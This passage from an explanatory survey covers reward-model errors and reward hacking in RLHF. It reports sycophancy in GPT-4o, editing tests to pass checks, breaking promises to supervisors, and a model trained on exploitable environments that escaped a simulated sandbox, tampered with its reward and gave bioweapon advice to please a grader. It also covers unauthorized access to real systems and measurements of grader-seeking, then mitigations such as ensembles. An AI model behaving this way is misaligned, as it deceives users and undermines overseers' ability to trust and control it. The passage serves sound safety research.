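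An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's overall advantage is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1,

which is positive once w exceeds one third. Raising w from 0.25 to 0.30 leaves the honest answer ahead. A second change of the same size brings w to 0.35 and puts the flattering answer ahead, although both scorers still give the same scores as before. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

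OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model generally looked good, but none of the tests that governed its release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions. The trial and the new reward signal both relied on people's immediate approval, so a model trained too heavily toward approval would tend to look like a success in the trial.

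In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioral problems, including deception and personality issues, could block a launch even when user trials looked good.

The evidence suggests that the problem was a wrongly chosen target more than a brittle scorer. Users in the trial liked the answers, so even a scorer that predicted their approval perfectly would have favored flattery. OpenAI didn't report how accurately its scorer predicted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so scoring errors may have added to the effect.

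### Errors that come from the raters

The two sources of error can be separated by adding one quantity to the definitions used so far. Let h(x, y) be the score that people would give an answer if they read it. As before, r is the reward model's score and r* is the true judgment. The total error is then

r − r* = (r − h) + (h − r*).

A reward model's score can be wrong because the model mispredicts people's judgments or because those judgments are themselves wrong. When gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers, the prediction error was very large, because anyone who read the gibberish would have rejected it. For a flattering answer that users enjoy, the prediction error can be zero while the error in people's own judgment is large.

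Most of the tests in earlier sections measure only the first bracket. Accuracy on held-out comparisons treats people's choices as correct, so a reward model scores well for sharing their weakness for flattery. Human checks on attacks have the same limit. Bukharin and colleagues' annotators could confirm an attack only when they noticed that the answer was worse, so an answer that fooled both them and the reward model would have counted as a failed attack.

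More data doesn't remove errors that labelers share. Accidental mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons, but if most labelers prefer agreement to correction, a reward model trained on a larger dataset learns that preference more precisely.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode includes rater error in its definition of sycophancy, describing answers that exploit "quirks in the human evaluators" to look better without being better. Years earlier, the simulated robot hand exploited the same kind of error by only appearing to grasp a ball. Correcting such errors means changing what people judge, for instance by asking them later whether the advice worked. OpenAI's plan to give weight to long-term satisfaction is a step toward this, though a satisfied user can still be wrong.

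### Goblins

Another case began with a scorer that overrated a detail of style. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced the frequent use of these words to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other responses.

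To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say whether a trained reward model or a prompted judge supplied this reward. Either way, the scorer gave higher scores for particular words, much as other scorers have for length or bold text.

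OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI thinks reused outputs helped spread the habit further. Once the policy mentioned goblins more often, some of its answers were used as examples in later supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned the habit from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

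OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it used those words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress them. The effects of a faulty scorer can therefore continue after it is removed, because the behavior it rewarded may already be in the next model's training data.

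This looks more like a brittle scorer than a wrong target, since OpenAI wanted playfulness, not goblins. But the error is hard to see in any single answer, because one goblin in a playful explanation may be charming, and a human rater might well reward it. The problem is repetition across thousands of conversations, which a scorer that evaluates one answer at a time can't detect.

### Caveats, notes to a reviewer and hackable tasks

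Anthropic caught a similar problem before release, in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning. The model kept piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers to satisfy a reward for honesty. It was also writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had carried this habit over from training tasks that did mention one. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier, changed the tasks and resumed training.

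The caveats clearly show a brittle scorer, because Anthropic wanted honesty but rewarded its outward signs. Fein and colleagues had found that reward models often give lower scores to correct answers that open by admitting uncertainty. An honesty reward can evidently have the opposite bias, so a developer who corrects one bias may create the other.

Many of the faults Anthropic found lay outside reward models. Laboratories now train heavily on reinforcement learning environments, each of which combines a task, a place to carry it out and a way to score the result. If the scoring checks only whether certain tests pass, a policy may earn the reward by editing the tests. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking,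 broken tasks and misconfiguration. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use longer.

To learn how such environments can affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that a model had already exploited in training or that reviewers had found exploitable. Anthropic then tested the trained model in simulations, some based on recent security incidents, in which another language model imitated the results of its actions. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, to give advice on building biological weapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

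According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model behaved no worse than an ordinary one on tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot when a normal user asked, but Anthropic could get it to comply by telling it that a grader would score the answer and making the grader clearly visible. Training on faulty scoring seems to have taught the model to do whatever a grader would reward, and to have changed its behavior elsewhere much less.

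Anthropic selected all 80 environments for their flaws, so the experiment shows how much damage such environments can do, not what an ordinary training run produces. Its relevance to real incidents is less certain. During security tests in 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and Fortune (2026) reported that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. The most worrying behavior was a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's later assessment of its own incidents found no single root cause in training for this tendency, which didn't increase over its training runs.

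### Policies that aim at the grader

A policy can exploit a scorer without knowing that it exists, but a reward-seeking model has some representation of its grader and chooses its behavior based on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

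Such behavior is hard to measure because the grader usually rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the same work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates what is rewarded from what the user wants by changing what a model believes. It uses synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbooks that all present some claim as true. If the claim were simply stated in a prompt, a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. The method has four steps.

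1. Choose a harmless feature of computer code that has two alternatives, such as building a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a loop.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they write comprehensions.

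If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. The documents need to give two parties opposing preferences, because a model that learns only the grader's preference might conclude that users share it. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials, when a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, decided that the leadership must support the law, and started using them.

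For the main comparison they converted the rates to log-odds:

Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), with logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)],

where R₁ is the rate in the first copy and R₂ the rate in the second. This gives proper weight to changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 1% to 10% and one from 45% to 54% are both 9 points, but the first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by only 1.4.

The researchers applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The tests pitted the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, and pitted those three against one another. Three code features, six pairings and two directions required 36 fine-tuned copies of each version. Averaged over 14 coding task sets, the grader's advantage over each rival was larger in the latest version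 than in the earliest. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents. The grader's advantage clearly grew on two of the four main task sets, and results were mixed on the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents swapped those preferences. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%.

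The late version had broken its promise about as often before it learned anything from the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded task completion didn't make it less honest. The 9% result is more informative, because the model became much more honest when it learned that honesty would earn reward, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership cared more about finishing the task.

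To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also measured two open models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by rewriting the tests. The table shows those results beside the results of the honesty experiment.

| Models compared | Behavior | Gap toward the grader, first model | Gap toward the grader, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early and late versions | Breaking a promise to finish a task | 16 points | 78 points |
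| gpt-oss-120b, before and after training to cheat | Writing comprehensions | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, before and after training to cheat | Writing comprehensions | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the tricks that the cheating models had learned, so these models' greater sensitivity suggests a general tendency to favor the grader. In a less successful check, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please users above all, but it still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this mainly to weak training, which is plausible because the original model had leaned further toward the grader.

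The o3 result comes from a single training run on mostly short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. If some documents were more convincing than others, that could inflate the gap for any one version, but it can't easily explain why the gap grew, because every version was fine-tuned on the same documents. The run also included no safety training, so the figures don't show how the released o3 behaves.

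Reward-seeking changes how a scorer's flaws can affect a policy. In the overoptimization experiments, a policy found an error by sampling answers until one scored highly. A model that acts on beliefs about its grader could exploit an error it had only read about. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had already found signs of this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). According to Højmark and colleagues, that study used the same kind of fine-tuning to instill beliefs about what reward models prefer. The models then acted on those beliefs. This is close to adversarial Goodhart, the deliberate manipulation of a scorer.

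A more robust scorer would leave a reward-seeking policy fewer errors to exploit, but the policy would still aim for reward. With a perfect grader, it would behave well whenever it predicted that it was being graded. Its behavior at other times would depend on tendencies that the reward never measured.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

On December 3, 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training set-ups and models. One prediction is that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

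An invented example shows why that is plausible. Suppose each environment has its own loophole worth 1 point of reward, while a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards gains 0.2 points in any environment. In training with one environment, the loophole earns five times as much as the general strategy. With 100 equally common environments, each loophole adds an average of only 0.01 points per task, while the general strategy still adds 0.2. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the general strategy on every task, but each loophole on only one task in 100.

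*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar conclusion from a toy model in which reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided that training is varied enough. The variety needed is roughly a straight-line function of the starting probability on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in that probability requires about the same proportional increase in variety.

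If the prediction holds for large models, a standard remedy for shortcuts, adding training tasks on which they fail, will be less effective. A policy that pads its answers loses reward on tasks where padding doesn't raise the score, but one that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards loses nothing, because its answers score as well as those of a policy that pursues its developers' goals.

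## Can a policy be trained to avoid answers whose scores are uncertain?

A policy can be trained to avoid such answers to some extent. Standard RLHF treats every score as equally reliable, so a mistaken bonus shapes the policy as strongly as a deserved one. Developers can instead lower the reward when several reward models disagree, or when an uncertainty estimate from a single reward model suggests that its score is unreliable. Both approaches usually delay overoptimization, but neither detects errors that reward models make consistently, such as their common tendency to favor longer answers.

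### Three rules for combining scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines into one. Reward models trained on the same comparisons often disagree about unfamiliar answers, so disagreement may warn that a score is wrong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k:

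- the mean, R = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- the worst case, R = min(r₁, …, r_k)
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, R = mean − λ × variance

In an invented example, five reward models score a bad answer 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 6.0, and all five score a good answer 1.4. The last column adds a second bad answer that all five overrate.

| Rule | Bad answer, one model fooled | Good answer | Bad answer, all five fooled |
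|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.04 | 1.40 | 6.00 |
| Worst case | 0.90 | 1.40 | 6.00 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.07 | 1.40 | 6.00 |

With the mean, a single faulty model decides the outcome, while taking the minimum or penalizing variance picks the good answer over the one that fooled a single model. None of these rules helps when all five models give a bad answer the same inflated score, because the variance is then zero and the minimum equals the mean.

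In this example, the variance rule picks the good answer only if λ is above about 0.16. Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for best-of-n sampling and found that most reasonable values worked well.

The worst-case rule needs no such setting but can be too cautious. Suppose four models give a good answer 1.4 and the fifth wrongly gives it 0.4, while all five give a mediocre answer 0.8. The worst-case rule ranks the mediocre answer higher, 0.8 to 0.4. The mean and the variance rule still rank the good answer higher, with scores of 1.20 and 1.12.

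Combining scores is also difficult because each reward model's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by a different constant without changing the Bradley–Terry loss. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points below the others', the minimum is always that model's score and the other models have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, 0.01 × (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

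### A test with synthetic preferences

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' synthetic set-up. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and their policy had 1.4 billion parameters. They trained five proxies on the same 46,000 labeled prompts, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate how often human annotators disagree.

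With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with a higher gold reward than the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives 70%).

The clean-label experiment is a weak test because even single proxies barely overoptimized within this range of n. The percentages are also hard to interpret because a reward's zero point is a convention. Win rates are more modest. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's answer higher than a single proxy's on about 58% of prompts, whichever rule the ensemble used.

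Overoptimization was harder to control with reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps of PPO without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. With a single proxy, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. The KL penalty was more useful here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where it acted much like early stopping.

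The variance rule seems to have worked as intended. With noisy labels, the variance among the five proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean, but only about 20% when it optimized the variance rule. Four proxies did nearly as well as five, but three did noticeably worse. Ensembles also helped when the proxies were larger or had more training data, so a developer can combine all three methods.

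Picking the single best proxy would not have been a substitute, because in one set of runs the proxy with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

Training on an ensemble with the variance rule eliminated overoptimization, as measured by the gold reward, but the policy could still get facts badly wrong. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single proxy named the right one, then repeated that it was a major hub until it reached the length limit. The policy trained with the variance rule wrote more varied text, but it placed the same airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south.

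### A test with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues studied three tasks. Two used human comparisons, one of summaries and the other of dialogue answers, and the third rewarded summaries for factual consistency with their source. From their 25 reward models per task and model size, they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretraining run, while those of a pretraining ensemble come from separate pretraining runs, which takes far more compute but makes them more varied.

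In best-of-64 sampling with 3-billion-parameter reward models, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the SFT model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same human data. The win rate was 87.3% using the mean score of a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% using that of a pretraining ensemble. The rule for combining scores mattered little. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the worst-case rule was slightly better only for the smallest models on summarization.

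Reinforcement learning gave a less encouraging result. The table shows the larger reward model's average score for summaries from policies trained with a moderate KL penalty (0.1) and a weak one (0.01).

| Reward used in training | 220M parameters, moderate penalty | 220M, weak penalty | 3B parameters, moderate penalty | 3B, weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.40 | −1.78 | 0.79 | 1.73 |
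| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | −0.39 | −1.31 | 1.07 | 2.36 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | −0.37 | −0.82 | 0.96 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty made the summaries worse under every kind of reward. The pretraining ensemble cut the damage by about two thirds. With the largest reward models, weakening the penalty still improved the summaries, and both ensembles clearly beat a single model.

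These scores probably overstate how well all the methods work, because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. Judging with a separate language model, PaLM 2, revealed more cases in which further optimization lowered the win rate.

Several bad habits persisted with every ensemble. Policies trained on the mean of five reward models still wrote lists and doubled the length of their summaries, as policies trained on a single reward model did. On the factual-consistency task, the policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors. Ensembles barely helped there, probably because that strategy is simple enough that every reward model scores it highly.

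A version of the earlier example about length shows why cautious rules miss such errors. The best answer has 300 words, but five reward models have all learned that longer is better. They award 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per 100 words. The mean rises by 1 point per 100 words and the minimum by 0.8, so neither gives the policy a reason to stop. The variance of the five rates is 0.02. For an answer of L hundred words, the variance rule with λ = 0.5 therefore gives

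R = L − 0.5 × 0.02 × L² = L − 0.01L²,

which peaks at L = 50, or 5,000 words. The models do disagree more about longer answers, but the disagreement grows too slowly to matter until the policy is far past the right length. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from their training data.

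### Why the two experiments reached different conclusions

In both experiments, ensembles beat single reward models, but some overoptimization remained when the KL penalty was absent or weak. Their results differ on whether an ensemble with a small penalty eliminates overoptimization. Three differences between the experiments probably explain most of this discrepancy.

The source of the reward models' errors matters most. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the noise favored no particular kind of answer. How a proxy fits such noise depends partly on its seed, and the proxies disagreed much more when trained on noisy labels. An ensemble is well suited to errors that differ from member to member. But human preferences contain consistent leanings, such as the slight preference for longer summaries, and every member can learn and exaggerate the same one.

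The experiments also measured success differently. Coste and colleagues relied on scores from a gold model that was itself trained on human preferences. If that model overrated long answers too, a policy that wrote longer answers would have appeared to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a larger reward model as a judge, but they counted lists, characters and copied text as well, which doesn't depend on a model's scores.

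The studies also differed in how long they optimized their policies. Coste and colleagues tracked gold reward against KL divergence over a single training run, usually 3,000 steps long, though they also saw stable results in runs of 10,000. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each penalty strength. They point out that a policy that reaches a given KL divergence early in a run may not yet have found the highest reward possible at that divergence. The step counts aren't directly comparable because the policies and training settings differed.

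For a developer using real human preferences, the second experiment is the better guide.

### Does disagreement mean that an answer is bad?

Ensemble penalties assume that answers on which reward models disagree tend to be worse. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in their synthetic set-up, using two reward models that differed only in their random seed. Disagreement barely predicted quality on ordinary answers from the SFT model, where its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05, but the correlation was −0.70 on answers from their trained attacker, Adv-RM.

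The gap may arise because ordinary answers cause little disagreement among reward models, and what there is may be mostly noise. Adv-RM was trained to provoke disagreement, so its answers vary much more in how much disagreement they cause, and many of them are bad.

The −0.70 correlation is also ambiguous because Bukharin and colleagues use the same symbol for disagreement defined either as the standard deviation of the models' scores or as r₁ − λr₂, the quantity in Adv-RM's reward. If the correlation uses r₁ − λr₂, high disagreement mostly means that the second model gave a low score, and the correlation would partly show that the second model was right.

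Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout training is not ideal, because it adds noise to the rewards of ordinary answers. A penalty that applies only to unusually large disagreements would avoid much of this noise.

### Merging several experts into one reward model

Ensembles also take a lot of compute, because every member has to score every answer. Developers usually compensate by using smaller reward models, which are easier to exploit. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) tried to keep the benefit of several models without the extra compute.

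Fu and Xue started with the SFT model and made eight copies, or "experts", of each feed-forward layer (these layers hold most of a language model's weights). One shared expert processes every token and contributes 75% of the layer's output. For each token, a small router picks two, four or six of the other seven experts to supply the rest. After training the model on preferences, they merged each layer's eight experts into one by taking a weighted average of their weights. They kept the shared expert's share at 75% and learned the other seven shares from 1,000 comparisons. The result is a single reward model of the original size.

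It scored a batch of answers in 382 milliseconds, the same as a standard reward model, while an ensemble of four took 1,544. Training took about two hours, compared with one for the standard model and four for the ensemble.

The policies had 1.1 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 nano compared their answers. The merged model trained with six active experts did best.

| Policy trained with the merged model, compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
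|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with a standard reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Policy trained with an ensemble, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Policy trained with an ensemble, worst case | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Policy trained with an ensemble, variance rule | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| SFT model | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |

The advantage over the ensembles was small, and a version trained with four active experts did worse than the mean ensemble (11.8% against 17.1%). The gold reward still fell after its peak, though by less than with a standard reward model. The reward models were also weak. The standard one ranked only 44.6% of a set of helpfulness comparisons correctly, worse than guessing, so the results may not carry over to reward models that developers would use.

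The merged model gives the policy a single score, with no estimate of uncertainty or sign that the experts would have disagreed. Averaging weights may smooth out an individual expert's odd preferences, much as averaging scores does, but it doesn't remove an error that all the experts learned.

### Estimating uncertainty from a single reward model

Another way to avoid the cost is to ask how much an answer resembles the training data. A reward model's final layer turns an answer into a list of numbers, e, called an embedding, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimated the uncertainty of the score as

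U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over all the answers in the preference data, I is the identity matrix, λ here is a small constant that makes M invertible, and b sets the overall scale. M records how much data the reward model has seen in each direction of the embedding space.

Suppose, for example, that an embedding has two numbers, and the training data contains 10,000 answers with embedding (1, 0) and 100 with embedding (0, 1). Ignoring λ, M has 10,000 and 100 on its diagonal. A new answer at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of b/100, and one at (0, 1) has ten times as much, b/10. An answer at (0, 5) is further out in the direction with less data and has an uncertainty of b/2.

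Unlike ensemble disagreement, this estimate grows directly with distance from the training data, which addresses part of Eisenstein and colleagues' criticism. But it measures distance only in the embedding, so it stays low if the network maps a strange answer close to ordinary ones. The proof behind the formula also assumes an infinitely wide network.

In a synthetic test with 7-billion-parameter reward models and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the uncertainty estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold rewards grew. On summarization, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, an ensemble of roughly the same total size, did not rise steadily with that gap.

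The training method built on this estimate, AdvPO, doesn't penalize each answer separately. It looks for the most pessimistic weights that are still plausible given the data, and applies them to the policy's answers as a whole. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's answers minus the average embedding of a set of reference answers, and let w be the reward model's final weights. Leaving out the KL penalty, the policy's objective works out to

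wᵀg − b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

the policy's estimated advantage over the references minus the uncertainty of that advantage. Two answers that are unusual in opposite directions cancel in the average, so the method is less pessimistic than penalizing every unusual answer. Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove this, and argue that excessive pessimism keeps a policy from improving.

GPT-4 and human labelers together judged the trained policies. On summaries, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO 75% to 18%, with the rest tied, and beat PPO with the small ensemble 77% to 20%. On dialogue, its margins were narrower, at 31% to 20% against ordinary PPO and 43% to 30.5% against PPO with the small ensemble. Part of the gain came from the reference answers, since AdvPO led by only 55% to 39% on summaries against a version of PPO that also used them.

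AdvPO needs the reward model's training data to compute M, and developers who use someone else's reward model often don't have it.

### Can a small change to the reward model reverse the update?

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward model errors do damage when they put an answer on the wrong side of its group's average, because GRPO then moves the answer's probability in the wrong direction. Their method, SignCert-PO, needs only the reward model itself. It measures the smallest change to the reward model that would move the answer to the other side of the average.

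Write h for an answer's embedding, h̄ for the average embedding in its group, and w for the reward model's final weights. The answer's advantage, its score minus the group's average, is

A = w · (h − h̄).

If the weights change by a vector of length τ, the advantage changes by at most τ × ‖h − h̄‖, where ‖h − h̄‖ is the distance between the two embeddings. The smallest change that can flip the sign of A is therefore

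Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where a larger ε makes training more cautious. Suppose two answers score 0.5 above their group's average, and their embeddings are at distances 2 and 10 from the average embedding. Δ is 0.5/2 = 0.25 for the closer answer and 0.5/10 = 0.05 for the more distant one. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training makes the closer answer more likely, at 60% of the usual strength, and makes the more distant one less likely even though it scored just as well.

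The rule can also make a below-average answer more likely, which seems less desirable. An answer that scores 0.1 below average at a distance of 5 has Δ = 0.02 and a multiplier of −4, so its advantage changes from −0.1 to +0.4. The worst-case and variance rules never do this, because they can only lower a doubtful score. SignCert-PO sets ε separately for each batch so that the rule reverses the sign of the advantage for a chosen share of the answers, which was 40% in one experiment.

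Ono and colleagues tested the method with synthetic preferences on summarization and on general instructions. The table shows how often the gold model rated each policy's answer above a reference answer, whether human-written or not. "Ensemble" is the variance rule with three smaller reward models. BSPO is a 2025 method that changes how the reward model is trained.

| Task and policy | SFT model | Plain GRPO variant | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
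|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
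| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, but its lead over plain training shrank from 39 points with the smallest policy to about one with Qwen2.5 3B on summaries. On instructions, plain training left both policies worse than the SFT model. With the larger policy, SignCert-PO beat the SFT model by only three points, less than the spread between its own runs.

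The ensemble did worse than plain training on every summarization task and better on both instruction tasks, which use the same benchmark as Coste and colleagues' experiments. Its three reward models together were about the size of the single one used by the other methods, so their small size may explain some of the worse results. It can't explain all of them, because the ensemble still did worse on the Pythia 1B summaries with larger reward models.

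SignCert-PO adds almost no time to a training step, whereas AdvPO made steps about 45% to 50% longer. SignCert-PO helped most when preference data was scarce. It also kept the policy to answers that the reward model could still score with some accuracy. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's answers stayed around 60%, while under plain training it fell toward 50%, which is chance.

SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. With a penalty of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and plain training, but SignCert-PO did better at 0.005 and 0.01. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, so a developer without a gold model could not tune them as well.

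The method tests whether a score is sensitive to small changes in the reward model, not whether the score is right. If a reward model has firmly learned that longer answers are better, small changes to its weights won't reverse its preference for a padded answer, and SignCert-PO will reinforce the padding at close to full strength.

### Training for the worst case

AdvPO is an example of distributionally robust optimization, which trains for the worst case within a set of plausible alternatives instead of for the average. In AdvPO, the alternatives are reward functions. Other methods use alternatives that have little to do with errors in the reward model.

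*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) guards against a mismatch between the preferences of the people who labeled the data and those of the model's users. Suppose 80% of the labelers like blunt answers and 20% dislike them, so that a blunt answer is worth +1 to the majority and −1 to the rest, while a gentler answer is worth 0.3 to everyone. The blunt answer has the higher average among labelers, 0.6 to 0.3. If the users are evenly split, the blunt answer averages 0 and the gentler one still averages 0.3. Training for the worst plausible mix of users favors the gentler answer.

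Sahu and Wells prove that their method learns from comparisons as efficiently as ordinary RLHF in favorable cases, assuming that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features. They report better results than earlier robust and ordinary methods on three sets of alignment tasks, including on mixtures of preferences absent from training. The worst case they consider covers shifts in what people want, so the method would not protect against a reward model that overrates a bad answer for every group of users.

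Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, address changes in the prompts, such as new wording or a different language. They cut each answer into up to eight stretches, usually where the policy was unsure of the next token, and compute a separate training loss for each stretch. One version of their method then lowers

average loss + √ρ × standard deviation of the losses,

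with ρ = 0.1, so that training concentrates on the stretches that are going worst. The loss comes from the reward, so this method relies on the scorer as much as ordinary training does.

Adding the robust term to the same training raised accuracy by up to 4.4 points on a set of competition mathematics problems and increased training time by about 16%. A second version, which weights the stretches differently, raised accuracy on a recent programming benchmark from 37.8% to 40.5%. The SFT model had also scored 40.5%, so the robust term only recovered what reinforcement learning had lost.

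## Can a reward model be trained to resist attack?

Training can make a reward model resist the kinds of attack it trains on, but it protects much less reliably against other kinds. In the broadest test so far, a reward model trained against four kinds of manipulation still failed 97% of the time against a fifth.

Ensembles and uncertainty estimates steer the policy away from a reward model's errors without correcting them. Adversarial training tries to correct them. Developers search for bad answers that the reward model scores too highly, label them as bad and add them to its training data. Other defenses edit the reward model's weights or try to make it ignore features unrelated to quality.

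### Training on successful attacks

Bukharin and colleagues built a defense that works in rounds and uses answers their attacker, Adv-RM, found by searching for disagreement between two reward models.

1. Train an attacker against the current reward model and keep the answers that pass the filter.
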